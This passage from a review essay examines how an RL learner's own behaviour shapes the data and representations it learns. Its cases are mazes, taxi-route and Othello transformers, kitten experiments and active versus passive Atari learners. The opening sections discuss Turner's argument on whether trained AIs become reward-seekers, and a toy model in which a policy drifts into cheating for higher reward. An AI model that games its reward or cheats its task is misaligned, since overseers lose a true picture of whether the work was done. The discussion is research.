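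Outside data also helps, since the robot can learn what is behind a glass door from another robot's recordings without going in. Generalisation can help too. A robot that has learned from wooden doors that red signs mean wet floors may apply the same rule to glass doors. But generalisation can also spread avoidance. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of someone who already runs from wolves, is frightened by a bear, and learns to run from large furry animals in general. That person now has even fewer chances to find out which of them are harmless.

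### Turner's argument about early behaviour

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, was mainly concerned with a different question: will an AI trained by reinforcement come to pursue reward itself? Turner calls a learner a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Many people took it for granted that sufficiently capable learners would turn out this way. Turner's case against this depends heavily on which rewards a learner ever receives, and it can be laid out in five premises:

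1. Reward acts on a learner by changing it. The training algorithm makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and this need not give the learner a goal of obtaining reward.
2. A reward that the learner never receives produces no such change.
3. The change builds on what the learner is already computing. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the robot is at that moment processing trash and cans, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and pick it up.
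4. A real learner will not try everything. An AI that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself.
5. By the time the robot understands that it could press the button itself, it already pursues clean floors. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and that it would then neglect the floors. So it leaves the button alone.

If all five conditions hold, the learner's early behaviour determines which rewards ever affect it. Even an enormous reward for pressing the button has no effect on a robot that never presses it.

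Turner sets aside the well-known theorems that reinforcement learning converges on an optimal policy because of the fourth premise. Value iteration, one method with such a guarantee, keeps a table of how much reward each state leads to and repeatedly passes these values back to neighbouring states. A huge reward on the far side of the world eventually raises the value of the learner's current location, and the learner sets off towards it. In Turner's example, if the theorems applied to people, everyone would end up travelling to wherever there was cocaine, whether or not they had ever tried it.

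In the comments, Turner described a learner that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it sets its probability of entering the maze to zero, it will never receive the update that would make it seek blueberries. In 2023, Turner added a note narrowing the argument to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly from the rewards received, without using a model of the environment to plan.

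For those methods, the second premise can be read off the mathematics. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, published in 2026 by a group working on AI safety, considers a policy that has one adjustable score per action and turns the scores into probabilities. On average, training changes the score of action i in proportion to

π_i × (r_i − r̄)

where π_i is the probability of the action, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward under the current policy. With the average at 1, a blueberry worth 100 has an advantage of 99. If the learner goes for it one time in a million, the product is about 0.0001, and at a probability of zero it is zero, however large the reward.

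Geodesic used this model to study two actions with equal rewards alongside a third that earns less. Whichever of the two equally rewarded actions starts out more likely gets larger updates and ends up dominating. When the two started out equally likely and the learner trained on small random samples of its own behaviour, chance in the first few samples often decided which one dominated. This supports the idea that early behaviour can have lasting effects, at least when the outcomes earn the same reward.

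The same model also limits the argument. Geodesic gave honest completion of a task an average reward of 0.8 and a way of cheating a reward of 1. A learner that seldom cheated at first learned to do the task honestly, but switched to cheating after enough further training. This kind of policy never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so continuous training on the average update always leads eventually to the action with the highest reward, though this may take a long time. With only these two actions, a small probability x of cheating grows at a rate of about 0.4x². The switch therefore takes a time of roughly 2.5/x, so a starting probability a thousand times smaller makes it take about a thousand times longer. With finite samples, a cheat that never appears in the data is never reinforced.

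### Objections

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of Turner's essay that real reward signals are imperfect, so a learner can find a difference between reward and the task without exploring anything unusual. Incomplete exploration would leave the learner pursuing the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed perfectly in practice, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating.

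This seems the most serious objection, because it puts the correction in situations that the learner visits all the time, and the trap preserves only errors that the learner's behaviour keeps out of its data. Steve Byrnes replied that other pressures, such as a training method's bias toward simpler solutions, could outweigh a slight advantage in reward. He also argued that incomplete exploration matters, because exploring perfectly would include dropping an anvil on one's own head.

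Wei Dai suggested that reward-seeking could begin when a learner receives its reward as a visible input. Curiosity may lead the learner to notice the number and consider trying to increase it, and training could then strengthen any slight tendency to do so. Quintin Pope answered that if the learner never explores in that direction, the algorithm has nothing to strengthen. Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, doubted that this would hold for long, since a learner that once considers trying harder for reward is likely to get hooked. Oliver Sourbut agreed with Pope that simple algorithms cannot reinforce an action nobody has tried, except through generalisation from other actions, but he pointed out that much of reinforcement learning design aims to ensure that learners explore enough.

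Jacob Cannell objected to the fifth premise, that a learner would foresee and avoid being changed. Cannell argued that a learner able to predict how the blueberry would alter it could also predict the blueberry's reward, and that a learner that plans with a model would go and get the blueberry. Cannell was willing to bet that EfficientZero, an existing program of this kind, would do so. Turner replied that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing, and avoided them, long before they knew anything about reward circuits in the brain. A discussion post, *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern, that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner later restricted the argument to model-free methods, which concedes part of Gwern's objection.

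Daniel Filan suggested that in a complicated environment, reward can reinforce the habit of trying new things, so a learner may become more exploratory as training goes on. Turner thought that with experience, the learner would come to try only new things that do not threaten its current values, which would preserve the blind spots at issue. Neither had measurements to support his view.

Training on a wider variety of environments may also favor reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* (2026) models a learner that can handle each environment either with a skill specific to it or by reasoning about how to get reward. Each specific skill gets practice mainly in its own environment, while reasoning about reward can improve through practice in all of them. In simulations, adding environments made reward-seeking more likely to win out over the specific skills, even when it started out rare, provided that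 it got better results on average and transferred between environments at least as well as they did. Both conditions are assumptions of the model, which its author calls a toy, but the post also notes that researchers have seen explicit reasoning about reward emerge in practice.

Language models weaken the third premise in particular. A model that has read about reinforcement learning has the concept of reward before it receives any, so training can strengthen its thoughts about reward. Turner's essay left this case open, and Turner has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than the original argument implied.

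## Experiments that change behaviour and keep the learning objective fixed

Researchers can test how behaviour shapes a representation by changing only how the learner moves. Earlier work varied the environment instead. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues proposed the "diversity hypothesis" that a network develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data are diverse enough at that level. They trained networks to play CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels, and found that the features became easier to interpret as the number of training levels grew. But a learner that keeps taking the same route can collect monotonous data even in a varied environment, and more recent experiments test that case.

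### A maze with one adjustable probability

Shilova and colleagues simulated a labyrinth that neuroscientists had built for mice. The path from the entrance forks in two at every position until, after six moves, it reaches one of 64 dead ends. The maze has 127 positions, and one of the dead ends holds the reward. The learner starts each run at the entrance and can go left, right or back. If it only shuttled between the entrance and the reward, it would use 12 of the maze's 252 one-way moves.

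Before each move, the learner's network combines its memory of earlier moves, the current position and the chosen action into 16 numbers that encode a prediction of what will happen next. After the move, another part of the network computes a second version of these numbers using the position the learner reached. Training makes the two versions more similar and reduces the network's errors in predicting the next position and whether the reward will be there. The researchers treated the 16 numbers computed before the move as the learner's representation.

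The learner has two ways of choosing actions. When exploring, it favours the moves that it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. This expected reduction affects only the choice of action and is not part of the training loss. When seeking reward, the learner builds a map of values from its own recent reward predictions and spreads those values along the passages it has recently used. It repeatedly moves to the neighbouring position with the highest value until it finds the reward. It then has to explore for seven steps.

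The experiment varies only p, the probability that an exploring learner switches to seeking reward at each step. At p = 0, the learner never switches. At p = 0.025, it explores for about 40 steps on average before switching, and at p = 0.05, for about 20. The researchers trained 30 learners with different random seeds at each value of p.

As p rose, the learners covered less of the maze and became worse at predicting where their moves would lead. The worse predictions were partly expected, because the researchers balanced the test across transitions, so a learner could not score well by predicting only the results of its most frequent moves.

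Learners that only explored had accurate models of the maze but no tendency to return to the reward. Learners with p between about 0.025 and 0.05 reached it fastest. Above that range, more reward-seeking made learners slower to reach the reward, and those with high p often failed to predict the reward at its actual location. They were following maps of value built from too little experience and so missed the experience that would have corrected those maps, which is an example of the return link from a poor representation to poor data.

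The experiment probably made this trap worse by requiring a learner that starts seeking reward to continue until it finds some. A wrong map can therefore keep it searching for a long time. A learner that could abandon a fruitless search might tolerate a higher p.

### Three measures of internal order

The researchers also used three formulas to measure how the network arranged its 16 numbers. In each formula, the 16 numbers are a point z in 16-dimensional space, so a walk through the maze becomes a series of points.

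The first measure, *spatial alignment*, takes a stretch of walk that goes steadily inward or outward and asks whether the points are in the same order as the depths in the maze:

ρ = |Spearman(PC₁(z₁, …, z_L), (d₁, …, d_L))|

Here d is the depth at each step, and PC₁ is each point's position along the line on which the points vary most. Spearman's coefficient ρ compares two rankings, so it is 1 if moving deeper into the maze always means moving the same way along that line.

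The second measure, *transition consistency*, is the share of each point's nearest neighbours that belong to moves in the same direction, towards the entrance or away from it. If the two kinds of move are thoroughly mixed and equally common, the share is about one half.

The third, *tortuosity*, divides the length of the path through the points by the straight-line distance between its ends:

τ = (Σ ‖z_{l+1} − z_l‖) / ‖z_L − z₁‖

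A straight path has a τ of 1. A path from (0, 0) through (1, 1) to (2, 0) has a τ of 1.41, because its two steps add up to 2.83 and its ends are 2 apart.

The more exploratory learners had representations that followed the depth of the maze more closely, separated inward from outward moves more cleanly and changed more smoothly along a route. The training loss has no term for any of these properties, so the differences must come from the data each network trained on.

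This is the most direct evidence so far that behaviour can shape a representation through the data, but it has limits. The network receives its position as an input, so it never has to learn to recognise a place, as a robot with a camera would. It also receives its action, and "back" always means towards the entrance, so the second measure concerns how the network arranges a distinction it was given. The researchers appear to have scored each learner on routes it took itself. If so, some of the difference could come from the routes rather than the network. They also did not alter the 16 numbers to see whether behaviour changed, so we don't know how much the tidier arrangement affects the learner's behaviour.

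The experiment also keeps the direct channel roughly constant but does not remove it, because every learner is trained to predict reward. The loss gives extra weight to the rarer outcome, which should reduce the effect of encountering the reward more or less often. Training the reward predictor separately, so that its errors could not alter the shared representation, would have removed the channel. The experiment did not test the link from reward to behaviour, because the researchers set p by hand.

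### The same model trained on the routes of mice

Shilova and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on the recorded routes of thirsty mice in the real labyrinth, where one dead end had a water port. They trained a separate network for each mouse, using that animal's runs in their original order. The networks chose none of the moves, and learning entirely from another's behaviour can cause problems for learners that later have to act.

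To measure how widely a mouse roamed, the researchers used normalised entropy:

E = −Σ p_i log p_i / log 127

where p_i is the share of its visits that went to position i. A mouse that spread its visits evenly over the whole maze would score 1. One that divided them evenly among the seven positions on the direct route to the water would score 0.40.

Networks trained on the routes of wider-ranging mice scored better on all three measures of order. Mouse C8 went repeatedly to the water, and its network had a compact representation without clear branches and made more accurate predictions along the route to the water than elsewhere. The network for B5, which explored widely, had a branching representation much like those of the exploratory learners. The mice roamed about as widely as simulated learners with p between 0 and 0.025, so even the more single-minded mice explored a good deal.

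These results are correlational, because nobody assigned the mice to explore more or less. They also include no recordings from the animals' brains. The representations come from the networks, and the study presents the results as a prediction about what recordings from mice might show.

### Three ways of driving through Manhattan

A larger comparison comes from networks trained on taxi routes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, wanted to know whether a network that predicts a taxi's next turn has learned the street map. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each journey as a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. Each of these items is a *token*. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next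 token. The journeys came in three kinds:

- Shortest paths between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- Noisy shortest paths, for which the researchers recalculated the best route under 50 random patterns of traffic.
- Random walks, which start at a random intersection and take random legal turns. The "destination" is simply where the walk ends.

No network received any reward, and none generated the routes it was trained on. The experiment therefore tests only how behaviour affects representation. It is still relevant to learners trained on reward, because a learner given a discounted reward for arriving would learn to take roughly the shortest path.

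All three networks predicted a legal next turn nearly every time, and the one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues argued that such tests are too easy. In their *compression* test, two different routes bring the taxi to the same intersection with the same destination ahead, so a continuation that the network rates as plausible after one route should also be plausible after the other. The researchers sampled 30 of the network's continuations of the first route, and the network failed if it gave any turn in any of them a probability below 1% after the second. The random-walk network passed in half the situations tested, and the other two passed in 10% or fewer.

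Detours had an even larger effect. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with other legal turns chosen at random, the random-walk network still completed almost every trip, while the shortest-path network completed 8% and the noisy-path network 3%. But the map the researchers drew from the random-walk network's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over one another. They concluded that none of the networks had recovered the true map.

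These tests are harder for the two path-trained networks than for the third. The compression test uses random walks, which are unlike the training data of a network trained on shortest paths. Detours also take that network outside its training data. Its failures show that what it learned does not carry over to other ways of driving, but they could have several causes inside the network.

### A map inside the random-walk network

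Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same networks and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave each intersection its own direction in the space of the network's activity. To locate the taxi on a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. They counted an intersection as decoded if this method was right at least 90% of the time, and 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk network met that standard.

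The network also uses this information. The researchers took scenes in which a taxi was one move from its destination and edited the network's activity so that it encoded the taxi at a different intersection, where a different turn would reach the destination. In 93% of 200 such scenes, the network chose the turn that was right for the false position. It chose that turn in none of the scenes without the edit, and in 8% when the researchers used randomly chosen intersections.

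The test for streets used eight probes, one for each compass direction, trained to predict which intersection a move would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections held out of their training.

If the map is this good, something else must cause the strange routes. Beckmann and colleagues traced them to how the network tracks its position. The directions representing thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger, and the network picks a turn that does not exist. More than half of these failures came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of comparable rides from the training distribution. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share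 of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. So even with an accurate map, the network had trouble using it in situations it had rarely visited.

The networks trained on shortest paths look very different by the same methods:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the training data | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data | until overfitting | 5 | 1 |
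| Parameters in the network | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Accuracy of a trained probe for position (Vafa and colleagues) | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Intersections decoded to the 90% standard (Beckmann and colleagues) | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually changes the turn as expected | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets recovered | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
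| Typical error when steering by the goal direction | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Trips completed with 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |

Goal direction is the exception to the pattern, because all three networks represent which way the destination lies. When the researchers set this represented direction to a chosen bearing, the taxi headed roughly that way, with errors far below the 90° expected by chance. A network trained on shortest paths can therefore have a usable representation of goal direction along with a poor map of the streets. That representation was still no better than the random-walk network's, which had the smallest error here too.

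### Why two scores for position disagree

A probe can read the taxi's position from the shortest-path network 91% of the time, but only 12.7% of intersections can be decoded, because the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of individual moments at which the probe was right, so an intersection with many visits counts many times. The second is the share of intersections that pass a 90% accuracy threshold, so an intersection decoded correctly 80% of the time doesn't count towards it.

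The methods of reading the position also differ. A trained probe can use any combination of internal variables that reveals the position. The method of averages works only if the network's activity at an intersection stays close to its average there. In an additional test on the shortest-path network, reported in the appendix to Beckmann and colleagues' paper, the trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, close to the original figure, while the method of averages was right 53.9% of the time.

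So the shortest-path network does contain information about its position, but less uniformly, and the information affects its turns less. Across all the scenes tested, editing the position raised the rate of expected turns from 3.8% to 26.8% in the shortest-path network and from 6.3% to 31.5% in the noisy-path one. In the random-walk networks, including two smaller ones, it raised the rate from almost zero to between 82% and 87%. The probe read position better than the averages did, but editing with its directions produced the expected turn only 20.5% of the time, against 35.5% for the averages, so a probe picks up some information that the network makes little use of.

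A similar caution applies to the low scores for streets, which partly repeat the low scores for position and should not count as an independent finding. The researchers trained equivalent probes to find the taxi's current intersection instead of the next one. At intersections held out of training, these probes were right only 50.3% of the time for the shortest-path network and 33.2% for the noisy-path one. A probe that cannot identify the taxi's current intersection is unlikely to identify where the next street leads.

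### Is it the driving or the amount of data?

The three networks differ in more than driving style. The random-walk network had 39 times as much data as the shortest-path one and was about 17 times larger. Comparing only these two cannot show which difference matters.

The noisy-path network is a better comparison because it has the same design and size as the random-walk network. It also trained on more tokens, 8.4 billion against the random-walk network's 4.7 billion, by making five passes over 1.7 billion tokens of data. Yet only 17.1% of its intersections could be decoded, so neither a small network nor a short training run explains its poor map. The amount of distinct data could still explain it, because repeating the same tokens five times is not equivalent to training on 8.4 billion new ones.

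To see when each ability appears during training, Beckmann and colleagues trained a narrower network on random walks and examined it at 12 points. Each update used 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,500 tokens. After 10,000 updates (about 0.66 billion tokens), 71.1% of intersections could be decoded, and after 30,000 (about 2 billion tokens), 95.1% could. This network had far fewer parameters than the noisy-path network, yet it formed a much better map from random walks than the noisy-path network did from more than twice as many distinct tokens. The training settings were not identical, but the gap is so wide that the amount of data is unlikely to explain it.

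The shortest-path network's poor map is weak evidence about the effect of driving by the shortest path, because the random-walk network would have scored about the same with that much data. The shortest-path network had 120 million tokens, and 12.7% of intersections could be decoded from it. In the random-walk network, 8.8% could be decoded after 1,500 updates (about 98 million tokens) and 21.8% after 3,000 updates (about 197 million). Most of the evidence therefore comes from the noisy-path network.

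More training on the shortest paths does not seem to help. Zhong, Liao and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on them for 30 passes in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026). A probe read the network's position correctly 92.6% of the time, but the network passed the compression test only 10.8% of the time. The best result on that test was 14.3%, with an objective that also made the network predict several steps ahead.

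The objective also affects what networks learn from random walks. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the random walks for six passes because performance had not levelled off after one. An ordinary network scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of its trips when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. Another network, which also learned to predict its own next internal state, scored 0.71 and completed 95%. Behaviour is thus one of several influences on the map, but changing the objective affected the compression score much less than switching from shortest paths to random walks did.

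Even the noisy-path comparison doesn't show which aspect of the driving was responsible. The noisy paths connect places where people took taxis, while the random walks start anywhere in Manhattan, so they differ in both the intersections they cover and how directly they travel. A fairer test would use the same starting points and visit each intersection equally often under both styles.

### When behaviour is also the answer

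The taxi experiment differs from the maze in another way, which affects how far its results apply to learners that predict the consequences of their actions. In the maze, the network is told which action the learner will take and has to predict the result. Its loss is

L = Σ d^π(s) Σ π(a|s) × [−log q_θ(s′|s, a)]

where the second sum is over actions, q_θ is the probability that the network gives to the position s′ that actually follows, and the other terms of the loss are left out. The policy π decides how often each example appears, but the right answer depends only on the maze.

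A taxi network has to predict the driver's next turn. Leaving aside what it can remember of the route, its loss is

L = Σ d^π(s) Σ π(a|s) × [−log q_θ(a|s)]

and the right answer is now π itself. Changing the driver changes the questions and the answers together. The objective is the same only in the sense that both networks learn to predict the next token.

This probably matters a lot for the map. A random walker at an intersection with three exits takes each at similar rates, so the network can do well only by giving all three a substantial probability, which requires it to distinguish intersections by their exits. A driver on a shortest path takes only one exit. In the shortest-path data, a legal turn that nobody takes therefore looks the same as a turn that does not exist. For example, turning back on a two-way street is legal, but no shortest path does it.

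Some results support this. Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-path network did worse on the compression test at intersections with more two-way streets. A shortest route that arrives from the south is unlikely to turn back south, but one that arrives from the east may turn south. The network then fails the test because it has accurately learned how the drivers in its training data behave. Beckmann and colleagues could recover the complete set of legal turns for 18.1% of intersections in the shortest-path network, 22.3% in the noisy-path network and 99.4% in the random-walk network. Always guessing the most common set would have been right for 9.6%.

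The taxi result closely models a robot that learns only by imitating its own past actions. The effect could be smaller for a robot that learns to predict what each action leads to, because one trip down a side street is enough to show that the street exists.

### Othello games by experts and at random

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison using the board game Othello, with a less useful result. The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next move from earlier moves, without telling them the rules or showing them a board. One network learned from championship games and the other from games of random legal moves. The championship network's top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the other network. The best probes for the contents of each square had error rates of 9.4% in the championship network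 and 1.7% in the other, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. When the researchers edited the network's activity so that a square appeared to have changed colour, its predicted moves could change to suit the altered board. This is evidence that the representation affects the network's behaviour.

Vafa and colleagues applied their own tests to these networks. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on championship games scored zero. When they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the first network produced a fully legal game 97% of the time and the second 5%.

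The championship set contained about 140,000 games, and the random set 20 million for training alone, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that the structure of the game is harder to learn from strategic play than from random play. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on sets of different sizes, both with and without earlier training on text. When the training set had 20,000 games, all 14 versions made fewer illegal moves after training on championship games than after training on random ones. GPT-2 without earlier training, for example, made illegal moves 17.7% of the time with championship games and 26.8% with random ones.

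That does not show that models learn the rules better from expert games. Yuan and Søgaard seem to have tested each model on the same kind of games it was trained on, and expert games are more alike, so a model can often choose a legal move by following common patterns. Such a model might fail in games that depart from those patterns. Nobody has compared the two kinds of training at equal size on the same unfamiliar positions, so for now the difference in size is enough to explain the original result.

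Work on chess also suggests that a network can learn the board from purposeful play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship Othello network had done poorly because its data set was small. He trained a network on 16 million chess games between people, about 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two championship collections, and found that it represented the state of the board. But that many human games include many weak and unusual moves, so the network's data was more varied as well as larger.

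Li and colleagues also tested how well a network handles a gap in its training data. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers removed every game that began with one of them, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on 20 million of the remaining games still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on the ordinary test set. The missing games follow the same rules as the rest, and a different order of moves can lead to many of the same positions, so the network could apply what it had learned from the remaining games.

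## Experiments that give two learners the same data

If behaviour affected learning only by determining which states a learner visits, two similar learners with the same data should learn much the same things. Psychologists tested a version of this idea on kittens in 1963, and their experiment later inspired one on networks that play Atari games. In the Atari experiment, the learner that didn't choose its own actions usually failed.

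### Two kittens on a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked while a mechanism carried the other around, so both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge and what looks like a steep drop. The active kittens distinguished the two, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

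*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a later experiment in which Held's group had kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed it with the other, so riding had not simply made them reluctant to move.

Other researchers found the original result hard to replicate. One team suspected that the passive kittens had simply paid less attention, so it tested kittens that could not walk around. Some watched toy cars race on a track, and others had a go-cart that they could operate by lifting their heads. The more attentive kittens learned to judge depth, while others with similar exposure to light did not. This suggests that kittens don't need to walk to learn to judge depth, although the go-cart kittens still controlled their own movement to some extent.

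*Where Is the Action in Perception?* describes another objection, that the passive kittens may have seen the cliff normally and lacked only the link between what they saw and how to move. Failing the cliff test therefore doesn't show whether a kitten cannot distinguish the deep side from the shallow side or has not learned to use that distinction.

### An active and a passive network

Researchers can match the experience of two networks much more exactly, as Ostrovski and colleagues did in a design they named "tandem learning." An active network chose the actions, and a passive network trained on the same batches of data. The two networks had the same architecture but different random starting weights, and both learned by Double DQN, a form of Q-learning. The batches came from a replay buffer holding the active network's last million steps. The passive network played only when the researchers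 tested it, and those games did not enter its training data.

The passive network generally failed to learn adequately across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. Some of these differences are harmless, because the choice of action hardly matters in many states of a game like Pong. The networks' value estimates tended to be similar for the action that the active network rated highest, and less similar for the others. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network also greatly overestimated the value of some actions, and the errors grew as training went on.

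Errors about rarely tried actions can ruin a policy, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a game has ten actions, and the active network takes its favourite 99% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. Each of the other nine actions then supplies only 0.1% of the data from a given state. Suppose also that the favourite is worth 10 and the others 8, and that the passive network has an independent 10% chance of overrating each of the others by more than 2. The chance that at least one of them looks better than the favourite is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

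The active network also overestimates the value of some actions, but it then takes those actions and learns from the results. The passive network trains on the same data, which may never include the actions that it overestimates itself.

### Testing three possible causes

Ostrovski and colleagues first considered *bootstrapping*, the use of a learner's own estimates as training targets, through which an overestimate for one state can inflate others. In Q-learning, the target for an action is

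r + γ Q̄(s′, a*)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a* is the action the network prefers there, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the network. The researchers replaced the passive network's targets with those of the active network, so that both networks trained on identical examples with identical targets. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping had made the problem worse without being its main cause.

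The second possible cause was the data distribution. The passive network came closer to the active one's score when the active one acted more randomly and so tried more of the actions it rated lower. Noise in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action, made no substantial difference. A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the passive network's failure. Adding data from the passive network's own play helped much more. The gap shrank substantially when this made up 10–20% of its training data and disappeared at 50%.

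The third factor was function approximation, meaning that a network generalises between states instead of storing a separate value for each. In small control tasks, the gap between active and passive learners was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. On Atari, the passive network shared some of the active network's early layers and trained only the rest. The passive network did better the more layers it shared, and matched the active network when it trained only the last layer.

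This last test comes closest to measuring the effect on representations. The final layer can only weight and add up features that the earlier layers compute, so the passive network's success relied on features the active network had learned. The researchers attribute this success to the passive network having fewer layers to train, and so less freedom to generalise in its own way. But they measured values and game scores and did not probe the networks for concepts, so it isn't clear whether the failing networks did not represent particular distinctions or represented them but assigned the wrong values to actions.

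### A copy that loses its skill

In the forked version of the experiment, the researchers trained a network normally for a while, then copied it. The original kept playing but stopped learning, and the copy trained on the original's games. Both had the same weights at the start of this stage, so at first the data came from exactly the copy's own policy. Even so, the copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

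The researchers also trained the copy only to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no bootstrapping. The copy's predictions on the data became more accurate, but its play still collapsed. A frozen policy takes nearly the same action every time it meets a given state, so its games contain little data about the alternatives. Training on those games can change the network's values for the alternatives as a side effect, and if one of these values rises too high, the copy chooses that action instead. Making the frozen policy act more randomly helped the copy keep its skill.

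### Which errors cost reward

There is an exact formula for how much reward a learner loses by acting differently from a better policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use it to study learners that imitate an expert:

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ d_h^π(s) [π_E(a|s) − π(a|s)] Q_E(s, a)

The sum is over time steps h, states s and actions a. J is a policy's expected total reward, π_E is the expert's policy and π is the learner's. Q_E(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then following the expert. The weight d_h^π(s) is the probability that the *learner* is in state s at step h.

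Training weights errors by how often states occur in the data, while lost reward weights them by how often the learner visits those states. The two weightings are similar for a learner that trains on its own recent experience, but they can be very different for a passive learner. If a state supplies 0.1% of the training examples and 30% of the learner's own visits, errors there count 300 times as much towards lost reward as they do in training. Once the learner starts collecting its own data, its visits to that state raise the state's weight in training too.

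The visited states therefore don't fully determine what a network learns. The data constrain the network in those states, but how it generalises to others depends on its design, starting weights and training. Two robots trained on the same recordings of a corridor could be wrong about the kitchen in different ways. By acting, a robot can correct its wrong guess only if that guess leads it into the kitchen.

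Viano and colleagues also proved that interaction can reduce what a learner must be able to represent. If the learner can ask what the expert would do in the states the learner reaches, its network only needs to be able to represent the expert's values, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. If it has only recorded demonstrations, and no stronger assumptions are made, the amount of data it needs grows with the number of states or the complexity of the possible expert policies. In experiments, their interactive method had its largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

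### Passive learners with a world model

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared active and passive learners on 31 tasks using DreamerV3, a program that learns a world model and trains its policy on experience simulated by that model. Passive learners again tended to do worse, although a world model might seem easier to learn passively because the environment responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. Even a small difference in starting weights eventually led to a large difference in performance.

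In a simple maze, places on the active learner's route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 37 for places on the tandem learner's route. Another passive learner, trained on the same stored data in a different order, reconstructed its surroundings as if it were near the goal when it was still far away. This is a single example, but it shows an error in the represented state as well as in the value of an action. Giving tandem learners the active learner's world model throughout training almost closed the gap between them and the active learner in one task, but left it large in another.

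Chen and colleagues found that adding 10% of self-generated data generally restored performance. A learner that collected data only when its world model did unusually badly on its own routes needed less than 6% on average. However, in a test on 55 Atari games in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), a network that produced 10% of the data it shared with a partner still did much worse than the partner. How much of its own experience a learner needs evidently depends on the task and the training method.

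The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of training an agent that operates mobile phones. Reinforcement learning on recorded interactions brought no improvement, while the same algorithm on live phones raised the success rate to 82%. The live agent also saw different data, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of acting from the benefit of better data coverage.

### When passive learning works

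Later results suggest that Ostrovski and colleagues were too pessimistic when they conjectured that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a single large network that learned 40 Atari games from recorded play and reached human-level scores. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found that passive learners often choose well in states like those in their data but fail in new states that their own policy reaches, which fits the tandem results. They also found that data with wider coverage helped.

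A learner can fail even when its data has wide coverage. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park et al., 2025) tested standard methods on four difficult robot simulations, with up to a billion steps of varied data for each. The methods still levelled off far below full success. In a simpler task that required a long chain of correct actions, errors from bootstrapping accumulated with distance from the goal. Using 64 steps of actual rewards before each bootstrapped estimate greatly reduced these errors. Bootstrapping can therefore be a major cause of failure in long tasks, which qualifies the 2021 finding that it only amplifies other errors.

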